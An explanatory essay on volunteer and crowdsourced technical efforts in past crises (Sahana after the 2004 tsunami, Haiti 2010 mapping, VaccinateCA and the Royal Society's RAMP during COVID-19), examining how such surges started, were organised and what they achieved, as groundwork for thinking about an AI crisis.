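# Volunteer and crowdsourced technical surges in crises, and what they could do in an AI crisis

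## What a volunteer technical surge is

In a volunteer technical surge, people with technical skills but no official role in a crisis response quickly organise to help, mostly unpaid. Programmers, statisticians, mapmakers, translators and security specialists find each other, usually online and within hours or days, and start producing something officials lack, such as a street map, a daily count of hospital patients or a registry of missing people. Many surges rely on *crowdsourcing*, splitting a job into small pieces and opening them to many people, often strangers. Such groups have worked in earthquakes, floods, a pandemic and a war. Their record is the best available evidence on what outsiders could do in an *AI crisis*, a period of days to months in which an AI system or its misuse threatens serious harm and normal institutions cannot keep up.

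Paid contractors can do the same technical work, but somebody has chosen them and can hold them to a delivery date, whereas surge volunteers can leave at any time. A standing reserve has its roster, training and chain of command in place before a crisis begins. Ordinary open-source software development is more like a surge, and surges borrow many of its tools and habits, but it seldom has to deliver within days.

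That last difference mattered in Sri Lanka after the December 2004 tsunami, when volunteers built Sahana, a set of web applications for keeping track of families, camps and aid. De Silva, Weerawarna and Weeratunga (*Humanitarian IT with Open Source*, 2007) concluded that the loose "bazaar" style of open-source work did not suit such urgent requirements. They wanted a dedicated core team and a strong release process next time.

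### What sociologists found about helpers

Sociologists studied the disorderly arrival of helpers at disasters long before anyone could help over the internet. *Rebel Food…Renegade Supplies* (Kendra and Wachtendorf, 2002) traces the observation back to Samuel Prince's study of the 1917 munitions-ship explosion in Halifax, and the standard vocabulary to a 1957 study by Fritz and Mathewson. Fritz and Mathewson used *convergence* to mean the movement of people, information or materials toward a particular point. They divided the people into returning residents, anxious relatives looking for news, helpers, the curious, and exploiters seeking profit. Kendra and Wachtendorf drew on more than 750 hours of observation in New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and added a sixth group, supporters who came to wave flags and thank the rescuers. In these terms, a technical surge is a convergence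 of helpers and information that doesn't require travel.

Disasters can draw very large numbers of volunteers. *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response* (Twigg and Mosel, 2017), a review of 120 documents, reports that 30,000 to 40,000 unaffiliated volunteers turned up at Ground Zero. The American Red Cross received 22,000 offers of help in two and a half weeks. After the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, an estimated 2 million people, a tenth of the city, volunteered in some way.

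Kendra and Wachtendorf give several reasons why officials in New York could not use many of these people. Many volunteers had no skill that the responders needed that day. Others belonged to no organisation that could vouch for them. Responders also depend on a shared understanding of needs, goals and resources, built through drills and years of working together, which strangers lack. Locals discounted the qualifications of even emergency professionals from other cities. The site was a crime scene as well as a disaster, and in the first week the identification rules tightened almost twice a day. Kendra and Wachtendorf quote an emergency manager from an earlier study who complained that the outer layer of helpers "creates as many problems as it solves".

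Volunteers who work from home create fewer of these problems, because nobody has to feed them or keep them out of collapsed buildings. But someone who understands the response still has to spend time reading their offers, judging who is competent and explaining the work.

People who converge often form groups. Stallings and Quarantelli (1985, cited by Kendra and Wachtendorf) called such groups *emergent*, meaning private citizens who pursue shared goals in a disaster through an organisation that is not yet institutionalised. Dynes and Quarantelli's 1968 typology, which they restate in *Organizational Communications and Decision Making in Crises* (1976), makes the idea more exact by classifying a group by whether its structure is old or new and whether its tasks are regular or not.

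- Old structure, regular task: an *established* group, such as police directing traffic around the path of a tornado.
- New structure, regular task: an *expanding* group, such as the Red Cross volunteers who run a shelter after a hurricane. Before the disaster it often exists only on paper.
- Old structure, non-regular task: an *extending* group, such as a construction company that digs through debris with its own crew and machines.
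- New structure, non-regular task: an *emergent* group, such as a civil defence director, a highway official and an army engineer who start running a flood response together.

A standing reserve is an expanding group. Most technical surges are emergent groups, often working alongside extending groups, which are existing companies or online communities that apply their normal skills to the disaster. In *A review of informal volunteerism in emergencies and disasters*, Whittaker, McLennan and Handmer (2015) also use the emergent and extending categories for informal volunteering in general, and identify culture and legal liability as the main barriers to more of it.

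Twigg and Mosel say that emergent groups appear when people see an urgent need that official organisations are not meeting. These groups improvise quickly, their members come and go, and they have little or no leadership for an agency to contact. Most dissolve when the crisis ends. Agencies have been glad to take crowdsourced data from online groups like these but much less willing to form lasting relationships with them.

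Most of this research, however, concerns sudden disasters in politically stable countries, with a bias towards richer ones. Twigg and Mosel say that very little is known about long crises or places in conflict. The research is therefore a good guide to an earthquake but a weaker one to a year of pandemic or a cyberwar.

### From Sri Lanka to Ukraine

Technical surges have a short history. Sahana's volunteers had a first system working within weeks of the 2004 tsunami, and the Sri Lankan government body in charge of relief adopted it. The earthquake in Haiti on 12 January 2010 drew far more volunteers. According to Meier and Munro (2010), in *The Unprecedented Role of SMS in Disaster Response*, a public crisis map went up at about 8 pm that day on Ushahidi, a free mapping platform created during Kenya's post-election violence two years before. Within days more than 1,000 people, mostly Haitians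 living abroad, were translating text messages that survivors sent to an emergency number, 4636. Other volunteers traced Haiti's roads into OpenStreetMap, a world map that anyone can edit, while engineers and scientists in a network called GEO-CAN marked wrecked buildings on aerial photographs. GFDRR's *Volunteer Technology Communities*, a review by the World Bank's disaster-risk facility, describes both efforts. In the COVID-19 pandemic the shortage was more often of data and analysis. The COVID Tracking Project, which began in March 2020, compiled testing and patient figures from every US state. That same month the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of sciences, began recruiting modellers from other fields through Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP). In early 2021 the volunteers of VaccinateCA telephoned Californian pharmacies to ask which of them had vaccine. In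 February 2022 the Ukrainian government sought a volunteer surge for war rather than relief, publicly inviting hackers to join an "IT Army" against Russian targets.

### Who uses the help, and what kind of work suits it

A surge achieves little unless somebody uses its output. The *host institution* is the agency, laboratory or research group that takes in volunteers or uses what they produce. RAMP's host institution was SPI-M, the group of academic modellers whose work informs the British government about pandemics.

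An *interface body* is an organisation that both volunteers and a host institution trust, and that turns individual offers into help the host can use. Twigg and Mosel report that after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, volunteers duplicated each other's work until an umbrella group, the Nishinomiya Volunteer Network, began to coordinate them and deal with the government on their behalf. The Royal Society was the interface body for Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP), and used its standing to bring in modellers from many disciplines, according to its archived RAMP page. It also gave the arrangement a clear end by telling volunteers in a later update that they need not feel obliged to continue after July 2020.

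*Onboarding cost* is the time experienced people spend making a newcomer useful, such as the days an epidemiologist takes to explain a model's code to a physicist who has offered to help. It is in effect highest when help is most welcome, because the people who could explain things are already overworked. EPCC, the Edinburgh supercomputing centre that ran the sign-up survey, recalls in *RAMP* that SPI-M was working at full capacity when the request for volunteers went out.

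*Divisible work* needs little explaining and can be split into pieces that people do separately, with little communication between them. GEO-CAN gave each expert a small segment of imagery to compare with pictures from before the earthquake. After Cyclone Nargis in 2008, forty volunteers at Google mapped 100,000 kilometres of road in Myanmar in four days, or more than 600 kilometres per person per day.

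*Checkable work* takes much less effort to check than to do. Tracing a road is an example, since anyone can lay the line over the satellite picture and see whether it fits. Projects can also improve accuracy through *redundancy*, having two or more people do or check the same piece so that one can catch another's errors. An epidemic model is much harder to hand to a crowd, because its parts depend on one another and finding the mistake in somebody else's model can take as long as writing a new one.

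### Counting volunteers and comparing cases

Accounts of surges often open with a head count, which can mean several different things. The COVID Tracking Project began with about a dozen people, according to The COVID Tracking Project's *Tech Partners*. UCSF, the Californian university that took over the project's records, later gave a figure of about 500 volunteers (UCSF, 2021). UCSF Library's *The COVID Tracking Project Archive* gives more than 800 volunteers and staff, and Wikipedia's *COVID Tracking Project* gives 250 to 300 active volunteers and about 30 paid staff. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since the largest probably includes everyone who ever joined, while a count of active volunteers excludes those who had stopped taking part.

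Sign-up counts can understate how many people offer help and overstate how many are put to work. EPCC received 2,028 responses to the RAMP surveys, from 44 countries. About half of the first 1,800 came from groups, according to Cyber Valley's *Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP)* (2020), and the University of Cambridge mentions teams of up to fifty people, sometimes more. If those 900 or so group responses averaged only five people each, the first 1,800 responses represented more than 5,000 people. But the batch that the organisers quickly made available to SPI-M numbered 70, though others joined RAMP's own initiatives.

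Hours worked would be the best measure of effort, but they are the hardest to find. GFDRR credits one network of crisis mappers with thousands of hours after the Haiti earthquake but gives no more exact figure. Even for small projects, the effort is hard to establish. Sahana's lead developer, Chamindra de Silva, contributed to two accounts that disagree. According to the paper by de Silva and colleagues, 40 or more contributors built the system in two to three weeks. De Silva's slides, *Humanitarian FOSS*, give more than 80 volunteers and three to four weeks.

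So the people column below says what each figure counts.

| Case | Need | People | First usable output | Duration | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahana, Sri Lanka, 2004–05 | Registry of families, camps, relief organisations and requests for aid | 40+ or 80+ contributors in all | 2 to 4 weeks | Weeks as a volunteer effort, then a paid core team | de Silva and colleagues; de Silva |
| Ushahidi map, Haiti, 2010 | Public map of urgent needs | Hundreds of volunteers | Map online the same day | At least three weeks | Meier and Munro |
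| 4636 text messages, Haiti, 2010 | Translating and locating calls for help | 1,000+ translators in the first days | About 48 hours to build the platform | About six weeks, then paid workers in Haiti | Meier and Munro |
| OpenStreetMap, Haiti, 2010 | Street map for responders | 600+ in the first month | Days | Emergency mapping, then training in Haiti | GFDRR |
| GEO-CAN, Haiti, 2010 | Building-by-building damage assessment | 600+ experts in all | Within a week | One assessment | GFDRR |
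| RAMP, UK, 2020 | More modellers for pandemic research | 2,028 survey responses, many from teams | Survey running in two days; first model output not dated | April to July 2020 | EPCC; Royal Society |
| COVID Tracking Project, US, 2020–21 | National testing and patient data | 250–300 active volunteers; 800+ including staff in all | About a week at most | Twelve months of daily data | UCSF Library; Wikipedia |

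The efforts that lasted took on paid workers or became more formally organized. Sahana gained five sponsored developers, the Haitian text messages went to paid workers, and the COVID Tracking Project hired staff. OpenStreetMap's humanitarian volunteers formed an incorporated body in August 2010 and kept working in Haiti with institutional backing. Ushahidi began turning its improvised crowd into a Standby Volunteer Task Force.

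Much of this account comes from people with a stake in it. Meier helped launch the Ushahidi map, and Munro coordinated the translators. GFDRR's review covered, among others, the network that had formed around its own damage assessment. The dates and rough head counts are probably still reliable. But claims like the US Marine Corps statement, repeated by GFDRR, that data from the Ushahidi map helped save hundreds of lives need better support than the word of the people involved.

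A large crowd or an early start does not show that the work was good either. Every case also has to be judged on speed, accuracy, coordination and safety. Speed runs from the first call to the first output that somebody acts on, so launching a website that nobody uses does not count. Accuracy needs an independent check, such as the ground surveys that other organisations used to verify GEO-CAN's damage map. Coordination is about avoiding duplicated effort and miscommunication. In Haiti, one partner began sending mass messages from the 4636 number without telling the translators, and the useless replies outnumbered real messages by at least ten to one. Safety mostly concerns people other than the volunteers. Sahana's designers made room in its registry for disaster victims' photographs, fingerprints and DNA samples, but left the security framework to protect such records for the second version.

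## Deciding to start and getting through the first days

VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that phoned California pharmacies to ask about vaccine availability, had a working website about fifteen hours after the tweet that prompted it. Most of the detailed history comes from Patrick McKenzie, who wrote the tweet and became the group's chief executive. His figures are an insider's, but journalists who covered the project at the time confirm the outline of its first weeks.

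California had unused vaccine doses while eligible people couldn't find any. McKenzie writes in *The story of VaccinateCA* (Works in Progress, 2022) that in mid-January the state reported having injected 27% of the doses it had received, which put it 49th in the country. Doses travelled through several supply chains with separate records, and eligibility rules differed by county. McKenzie told the podcaster Patel in *Patrick McKenzie* that people looking for a dose for themselves or a relative were calling 20, 40 or even 60 places.

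### The first night

McKenzie worked for the payments company Stripe, lived in Tokyo and had about 100,000 followers on Twitter, according to McClurg (2021). At 8:43 p.m. California time he suggested that somebody call every place that might have vaccine and list the ones that did. He offered to pay for the servers. Within an hour Karl Yang had opened a chat room on Discord and was inviting friends from the technology industry. KFF Health News' *Tech Companies Mobilize to Schedule Vaccine Appointments, But Often Fall Short* reports that 70 people had joined by 12:24 a.m. About ten of them worked through the night as coordinators. They collected lists of healthcare providers, set up a shared spreadsheet and built a website on top of it.

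The volunteers didn't yet know whether pharmacists would tell a stranger if they had vaccine. At 9:30 the next morning, McKenzie called a San Francisco pharmacy and asked, without introducing himself, whether a 65-year-old could get the vaccine there. The pharmacist said they had none and told him to check back in two weeks. The pharmacist's willingness to answer showed that the method worked, and the other volunteers started calling too. The website was live by noon. By the end of the day, the volunteers had made about 125 calls and found 24 places with vaccine.

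Sources disagree by a day about the date of the tweet. KFF Health News and the caption in McKenzie's essay both give 14 January, but it was already the afternoon of the 14th in Japan when he posted it. McKenzie puts the first calls on a Thursday, and 14 January 2021 was a Thursday, so in California the tweet went out on the evening of Wednesday the 13th. The project's day count is consistent with that date. The team called the night of the tweet Day 0 and put its national site online on Day 100, which Willison (2021), an engineer on the project, remembers as a Friday. A hundred days after 13 January is Friday 23 April.

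The date when the site first got somebody vaccinated is less certain. In April 2021 McKenzie wrote on his website, Kalzumeus, that anecdotal reports of this came in within 24 hours of the launch. In a later essay, he dated the first vaccinations he was sure of to Day 6, when two parents got doses because their adult child had heard about the site on Day 1. Either way, the information was good enough to act on within a day. Volunteers also kept arriving, with McClurg counting 250 in less than a week and KFF Health News about 300 after a little more than two weeks.

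### Why it could start so fast

Pharmacists knew whether their pharmacy had vaccine and whom the staff would give it to. No database reliably recorded this, but volunteers could call and ask, since pharmacies publish their phone numbers. California had about 6,000 pharmacies. McKenzie reckoned that one full-time caller could reach 100 a day, so 60 callers could check the whole state daily, or 20 could check it every three days. The calls were easy to divide among people and needed no medical training, which was fortunate because nobody on the team had a background in epidemiology or in providing health care, as McKenzie told Alethios in *Patrick McKenzie*.

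The team wrote very little software at first. Callers typed what they learned into Airtable, an online spreadsheet that also works as a database. Every few minutes, a script exported the results to a plain website with no server program behind it, so the site was cheap to run and hard to overload. When the volunteers began discussing who would pay for which service, McKenzie put $20,000 of his savings on a prepaid card and posted the card's details in the chat.

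The quick start also depended on who these people were. The first volunteers were mostly friends and colleagues of the coordinators, who recruited them by text message after dinner, so from the first hour they could trust each other with the data. They could also give up a night's sleep and a day's work. Someone with the same idea but without their audience, friends or savings would probably have needed much longer.

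The volunteers didn't need anyone's permission. American law broadly protects people who publish true facts, and the volunteers had no contracts with pharmacies limiting what they could say. When funders later asked the team to repeat the project in another country, contacts there warned that a local group that embarrassed the government would be arrested and beaten. American officials had the legal power to make the same phone calls but faced other obstacles. McKenzie says they could collaborate with volunteer organisations but not use volunteers' work directly, and that one explanation he heard was union labour rules. He never learned why no agency hired a call centre.

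### From a website to a supplier of data

The coordinators expected callers to burn out within days. They had no legal protection if something went wrong, and they were funding everything themselves. On Day 8 they made McKenzie chief executive with a mandate to raise funds and set up a non-profit. The same day, a technology company lent them part of its call centre in Guadalajara, Mexico, which started calling on Day 12. Volunteers had been struggling to make a few hundred calls a day, and five paid agents raised the daily total above 500.

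Some calls led to problems being fixed as well as recorded. A Rite Aid pharmacist in San Bernardino County told a caller that patients should book on the county's website. The caller had often checked that website and had never seen a Rite Aid listed. All 13 Rite Aids in the county had vaccine but had received no bookings, because their data had never reached the booking system. The pharmacist called the county, which fixed the fault in about half an hour. The team estimated that the fix freed more than 500 doses.

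The biggest change was that Google began publishing the volunteers' data. VaccinateCA's own site peaked at tens of thousands of users a day, a tiny audience next to Google's. Google had been trying to find out where the vaccine was, but had reliable information for only 127 sites in California. One of the coordinators worked at Google and found the team responsible, which questioned the volunteers at length about how they chose whom to call and how they corrected errors. From 2 March 2021, Google's search and maps showed VaccinateCA's listings, which added about 5,000 sites. Google had become the host institution, in the sense used earlier, and the volunteers' own website was now secondary.

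The project was approaching Airtable's size limits, so Willison and others built a replacement database called VIAL. They used it for calls to Oregon, the project's first state outside California, for more than a week before switching off the old system. Ready-made tools had let the project start in a night, but the team had to rebuild in the second and third months, while people were using the data every day.

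Relations with government began informally because the group had not incorporated. Officials who liked the work forwarded its emails to each other. Then the state gave the team an unofficial telephone contact, on the understanding that nobody would talk about it, and the governor's office sent the team people who had offered to help with the pandemic. Alameda County asked for a map it could put on its website and had a working link 30 minutes later, according to Kalzumeus. McKenzie recalls at least four county health departments using the map.

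Federal officials had chosen a different partner, VaccineFinder, a service run from Boston Children's Hospital, to become the national site, Vaccines.gov. VaccineFinder received stock reports directly from pharmacy chains, but McKenzie says that some chains had opted out of publication and that doses controlled by the states, about half the national supply, were missing. He gives a second-hand explanation for the missing state doses, which he calls a theory, that governors did not want the president to take the credit. The two projects agreed to exchange data, and VaccinateCA held back its publicity to avoid upstaging the official launch. It announced its national site, Vaccinate the States, on 4 May, right after President Biden announced Vaccines.gov.

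To cover the country, the volunteers relied less on phone calls. Many county health departments announced their clinics only on Facebook, so volunteers divided up the 3,143 US counties, followed the departments' pages and typed in new announcements. Others wrote programs to read official websites. One contributor who did this for Illinois was still in middle school. Google had no agreement with him, but it had one with VaccinateCA, which could check his listings and pass them on, acting as the interface body for small projects like his. In May VaccinateCA was tracking more than 75,000 locations.

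### Money and closing down

The project cost about $1.2 million. Roughly half paid a staff of about ten, and the rest paid for call centres. My Turn, the appointment website that California commissioned from contractors, cost more than $50 million in 2021.

Even so, McKenzie spent about half his time from Day 8 to Day 160 raising and accounting for money. One chief executive pledged $100,000 the morning after McKenzie's email and sent it the same day, but other funders took six weeks to decide. By then it was May, and they considered the supply problem solved because the people they knew had been able to get vaccinated. McKenzie told Patel that he had wanted about $2 million, enough to last until the end of August, and that the final $100,000 came from his daughter's college fund. Some funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to give where money does the most good, later told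 him they would have paid if he had asked.

The staff left at the end of June. Volunteers kept the automated feeds running for a few more weeks. In early August, the team shut off the feeds and redirected its websites to Vaccines.gov.

### Did it save thousands of lives?

McKenzie says in Complex Systems' *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten* that the effort "probably ended up saving a few thousand lives". When Patel introduced him, he gave a larger figure, a "high four-figure number", without showing a calculation.

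McKenzie based his estimate on a rule of thumb that, early in the rollout, giving one dose one day sooner saved 0.0001 lives on average, so 10,000 *dose-days* saved one life. He believes the partnership with Google brought vaccination forward by "many millions of dose-days". A million dose-days would save 100 lives, so "many millions" suggests several hundred. Saving three thousand lives would take 30 million dose-days, for example three million people each getting a dose ten days sooner. By this rule, the San Bernardino fix, the most dramatic one McKenzie describes, saved about one life if the 500 doses would otherwise have waited another twenty days.

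Nobody measured how many dose-days the site gained. In April 2021 McKenzie wrote that the site had served millions of users and that hundreds of thousands of them had got vaccinated. If 300,000 people got their dose a week sooner because of the listings, that would be 2.1 million dose-days gained and about 210 lives saved. Counting Google's users could make this estimate many times larger, but Google has not published how many people found vaccine through the data.

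The rule also fits the early weeks much better than the later ones. Old people were at by far the greatest risk and were among the first to qualify, so each dose-day saved fewer lives as the campaign went on. McKenzie wrote in April that most of the American lives the vaccine would save had already been saved. VaccinateCA reached its largest audience only after the Google partnership began in March, and it reached most of the country later still.

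A more basic difficulty is that if a pharmacy was going to use all its doses that day anyway, a listing only changed who got them. The listings sped up the campaign only where doses would otherwise have sat unused. In early 2021, KFF Health News reported the objection that no website could create more vaccine. Critics also thought such sites mainly helped people with computer skills and free time, who often weren't those most at risk. San Bernardino shows that some doses were sitting unused. But officials later told McKenzie that California had also been undercounting its injections, so there were fewer unused doses than the 27% figure suggests.

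VaccinateCA was hardest to replace between mid-January and early March, when it was also smallest. The state's site, My Turn, appeared in late January but could not show available appointments until early March. By April, My Turn accounted for about a quarter of new daily appointments in California. Volunteers in Georgia, New Jersey, Michigan and Texas built sites like VaccinateCA, so if it had not existed, somebody else in California might well have built one a week or two later, though perhaps without the calls.

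As a check on scale, *Vaccinations Against COVID-19 May Have Averted Up To 140,000 Deaths* (Gupta, Cantor and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the entire US vaccination campaign was associated with 139,393 fewer deaths by 9 May 2021. The project worked almost entirely in California until late April. California has about an eighth of the US population, so its proportional share would be about 17,000, and three thousand lives would be more than a sixth of that. The comparison is rough, since the effect varied between states and doses given by 9 May also prevented later deaths, but it makes a high four-figure number very hard to believe.

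Some hundreds of lives saved seems a fair guess. A few thousand is possible if Google's audience was large and many of the doses it led people to would otherwise have been given later. A proper test would need data on how much sooner the listings got people their doses, and an epidemic model like the one that Lewis, of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, used to simulate vaccines arriving 30 to 90 days earlier. But saving even 100 lives would justify the project's $1.2 million cost, at $12,000 per life, not counting the volunteers' time.

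### Checks to make before starting

The experience of VaccinateCA's volunteers suggests four things an organiser can check in an hour or two, although the volunteers themselves did not use a checklist that night.

**Is there really a gap?** News reports of people making dozens of calls were good evidence that no usable list of vaccine locations existed. Stronger evidence came five or six days in, when somebody in authority asked the volunteers for their list. Until then, McKenzie had assumed that the government knew where the vaccine was and was just bad at publishing it. The COVID Tracking Project started from a similar gap, the lack of complete national testing figures. It is easy to see a gap where there isn't one. The pandemic forecasting group EpidemicForecasting built a dataset of government policies that duplicated other people's work. An easy way to check is to ask the likely users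 what they rely on now.

**Will somebody else fill it soon?** In January, rumours spread that an official site was about to launch. For the first couple of weeks McKenzie told the team that they were a stopgap and would hand everything over to a better-resourced organisation when one appeared. Then they met the people he had in mind and learned that no such organisation was going to take over. Starting would still have been sensible if the rumours had been true, because a night's work is worth doing even if it is useful for only a week. A system that takes two months to build makes sense only if the official one is much more than two months away.

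**Can a first version help someone within a day?** The volunteers' plan depended on pharmacists answering a stranger's question, and they tested it with one phone call. If the pharmacist had refused, they would have lost one night. Helping someone that quickly meant leaving things out. When the team wanted to translate the site, McKenzie refused. He was right to put better data first, but he also expected translation to take weeks, and a group of volunteers who ignored him had a working prototype overnight. Spanish and Chinese versions went up on Day 18.

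**Can a mistake be undone?** In the first days, a public official warned the team that a wrong listing could send an elderly person or a front-line worker on a wasted journey. McKenzie replied that this was a reason not to publish a wrong map, but that an imperfect one could start helping at once and improve over time. Five days later the official wrote back, impressed, and offered to help. The warning was still fair. KFF Health News found users who complained of inaccurate listings, often because state and county rules on age disagreed. The volunteers could correct an entry within minutes, but that did not help anyone who had already made a wasted trip.

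The team also worried about harming pharmacies. Each call took up a busy pharmacist's time, but they went ahead because one published answer could spare that pharmacist many calls from patients. They also promised to delist any provider that asked. McKenzie says in Complex Systems that they were terrified that a correct listing could send a crowd to a pharmacy that people relied on for insulin. Harms like these are tolerable when they are small and somebody notices them quickly. But if a volunteer group publishes patients' names or breaks a hospital's computer system, correcting its data won't repair the damage.

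Listings also become inaccurate when nobody updates them. Volunteers in other states could easily copy the website, but most could not keep making hundreds of calls a day for months. VaccinateCA had the same problem after its staff left. Google and other partners were treating its data as reliable, but it would soon have become unreliable without people to check it, so the team shut down the feeds.

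## Matching volunteers to work and keeping them

VaccinateCA's coordinators could give almost any newcomer a list of pharmacies to call. The organisers of Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP), the Royal Society's volunteer programme, had plenty of skilled people but few jobs a newcomer could start the same day. They opened their survey on 27 March 2020 and closed it a week later with 1,854 responses, according to EPCC. By the end of April they had paired about 70 volunteers with existing modelling teams.

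### How RAMP chose people

RAMP's first purpose was to relieve SPI-M, the academic modellers who advise the British government on pandemics. Dangerfield, Abrahams and colleagues (2022) report in *Getting the most out of maths* that just over 20 academics attended SPI-M's meetings in January 2020. They did this on top of their university jobs and normally met a few times a year. By March the government was sending them several requests a week. Researchers from other fields were also writing to the leading modellers to propose collaborations. Some modelled animal diseases, while others had no related expertise. Dangerfield and colleagues say that the offers were well meant but put "huge pressure" on people who had no time to spare, and that potentially useful offers got lost among the rest.

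The survey meant that RAMP's organisers, rather than the modellers, sorted the offers. They dealt first with requests from SPI-M teams, which typically wanted somebody who knew a less common programming language or a particular software platform. Among people with the right skill, the organisers preferred those who could give a large share of their time. The Royal Society explained these rules to volunteers on 16 April and admitted that it had more people than it could use within weeks or even months.

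Offers from groups were harder to place. The Royal Society reported about 500 responses from outside the universities, including some from energy, finance, engineering and retail companies. Some large teams and whole departments offered to help with any coding, but there were more of them than there were epidemic modelling teams that could make good use of them.

The organisers planned to give work that could be split up, such as reading papers and moderating discussions, to people with only a few spare hours. They suggested that anyone without a task by the end of April watch recorded lectures on disease modelling from the Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematics research centre in Cambridge, and then join RAMP's online forums. They asked people who wanted to withdraw to leave the mailing list without writing in, so that nobody would have to answer a few hundred more emails.

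### New teams for the surplus

By mid-June RAMP had deployed at least 200 volunteers. EPCC's final count is of survey responses, some of which came from teams. The organisers offered the volunteers behind 93 responses to 28 groups within SPI-M, and those behind another 118 to 11 other organisations and teams. In total, they offered volunteers from 211 of the 2,028 responses, or about one in ten, and more than half of these were offered to groups outside SPI-M.

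Much of this outside work was on new epidemic models. The government had several sources of modelling advice, but only one, a model from Imperial College London, simulated the whole country in great social and geographic detail. Independent models of similar detail would show whether its predictions depended on its particular assumptions. SPI-M's teams were too busy forecasting to write any, so RAMP's organisers picked a few groups that already had experience or were making fast progress, and sent them volunteers.

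*The Royal Society RAMP modelling initiative* (Ackland, Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues, 2022) describes the volunteers' work. Mathematicians in Cambridge wrote PyRoss, a code library for models that divide the population into compartments such as "susceptible" and "infected". Physicists in Durham wrote JUNE, which simulates individual people. A group of Scottish animal-disease modellers grew into a consortium of more than 100 scientists. Other volunteers studied how droplets move through buildings, how shoppers move through supermarkets and which existing illnesses made COVID-19 more dangerous. A team at Edinburgh stress-tested the Imperial College code.

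The new teams had their own leaders and so took little of SPI-M's time, but they lacked SPI-M's position. They needed detailed patient data, which even SPI-M found hard to get. In August the Royal Society said that difficulty getting this data had so far kept their models from directly informing policy. At least one model did inform policy later. EPCC reports that the Scottish Government, SPI-M and the UK Health Security Agency all adopted a code by Graeme Ackland and David Wallace of Edinburgh. A later section discusses whether volunteers' models were accurate.

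### Two rounds of paper review

RAMP also helped SPI-M with its reading. SPI-M's modellers hardly had time to read each other's work, and scientists produced more than 125,000 articles related to COVID-19 in ten months. More than 30,000 of these were preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

In the first round of review, any volunteer could nominate a paper on RAMP's forums, comment on it and rate its rigour and relevance to policy. Moderators led by staff at the University of York picked out the promising papers, and a small triage team passed these to the Rapid Review Group, a pool of more than 100 experts run from Oxford. The group also took papers directly from SPI-M and government departments. It usually commissioned two reviews of each paper it accepted. Reviews often came back within 24 to 48 hours, with a short summary of the paper's assumptions and conclusions for government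 advisers.

By August, forum members had discussed more than 250 papers and reports and sent about 10% of them, roughly 25, to the Rapid Review Group. The group had considered about 60 nominations in all, so more than half came from elsewhere, and had commissioned reviews of just over 40. At two reviews per paper, that is about 80 reviews, or less than one per reviewer in four months. Ackland and colleagues attributed the fast turnaround to the emergency and the Royal Society's standing, but having so many reviewers for so few papers must also have helped, since someone was usually free that day.

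Reviewing suited outsiders better than model-building did. A statistician can judge whether a paper's method supports its conclusion without access to SPI-M's code or data, and SPI-M's modellers need to spend time on the paper only if it passes. The Rapid Review Group also ended naturally, when it was no longer needed. As fewer new papers appeared, forum activity fell, and the Royal Society eventually closed the forums for lack of engagement.

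### What fifteen person-years amounts to

Ackland and colleagues say that RAMP gave the existing epidemiology groups more than 15 person-years of work at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. At 220 working days a year, that is 3,300 days, or about 1.6 days for each of the 2,028 responses. The average per person was lower, because about half the responses came from teams. Michael Cates, the Cambridge physicist who chaired RAMP, told EPCC that independent modelling efforts received more than the same amount again. The total is therefore at least 30 person-years, or a little over three days per response.

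Contributions were very uneven, so the average is misleading. If the 15 person-years all came from the 93 responses offered to SPI-M's groups, each response accounted for about 35 working days over four months, which is a serious contribution. Most of the other respondents contributed nothing to RAMP because it had no work for them.

It is harder to tell what those days achieved. Plus, an online mathematics magazine, reports that the volunteers seconded to SPI-M had published or submitted around 50 papers and reports by December 2020. The Royal Society said in June that volunteers had materially improved the scientific advice going to government. But Dangerfield and colleagues looked at RAMP and two related mathematical initiatives and found few examples of tangible effects on decisions in the Cabinet Office, partly because the research institutes involved lacked staff who could write for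 policymakers. Cates and other RAMP organisers co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from inside the project. Still, a volunteer who speeds up someone else's forecasting code may help a great deal without visibly affecting a policy decision.

After the volunteer phase ended in July 2020, a research grant kept the forums going for a time, and RAMP encouraged its teams to apply for their own funding. By August they had submitted six bids worth well over £4 million, which suggests many of them thought the work had become too large to do for free.

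### Would an interface body have been enough?

Ackland and colleagues argue that emergencies call for an interface body between government and volunteers. In their view, people inside institutions are slow to act when something new happens, because they work under rules designed for normal times and an honest mistake can end their careers. Volunteers are freer and can move quickly, but nobody knows beforehand who will turn up or what they will be able to do. Government departments are used to dealing with established organisations and don't know how to work with a crowd. The Royal Society served as the interface, and Ackland and colleagues suggest it was perhaps the only body in the UK that could have persuaded so many scientists to work unpaid at such short notice.

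The argument is convincing, though limited, and the emails SPI-M's modellers were getting before RAMP show what happens without an interface. Ackland and colleagues also say that the UK has thousands of volunteers who can be deployed within days if somebody organises them fast enough. RAMP received offers within days, but it took a month to place 70 people and until mid-June to reach 200.

*Improving modelling for epidemic responses* (Sherratt, Carnegie and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason for the delay. It reports on a one-day workshop in March 2023 with 27 people who had worked on the British modelling response, some of whom had sat on SPI-M. They recalled that teams needed more people but were working so reactively that they struggled to bring new starters in properly or hand tasks over to them, even when they had the resources. Key tasks often depended on one or two people. The group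 was small, mostly from London, and discussing new staff in general rather than RAMP's volunteers, but volunteers would have run into the same problem.

An interface body can find a physicist with the right skills and ask 1,800 other people to wait, but only someone who works on a team's model can explain it to her. RAMP did best when it worked around this limit by supplying SPI-M with people whose skills needed little explanation, setting up new teams under their own leaders, and giving everyone else papers to read.

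### U.S. Digital Response

In the same month as RAMP, technologists in the United States set up U.S. Digital Response to match volunteers with state and local governments. It launched on 16 March 2020, and more than 2,500 people signed up in two weeks, according to the OECD's *U.S. Digital Response*. RAMP had surveyed volunteers and then looked for places to put them, whereas U.S. Digital Response built each project around a request from a government.

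Officials filled in a web form. They didn't have to know what software or kind of engineer they needed, as long as they could describe their goal. They usually got a response within 24 hours, though finding the right volunteer could take longer, according to Route Fifty's *Need Help With Covid-19 Tech?* (2020).

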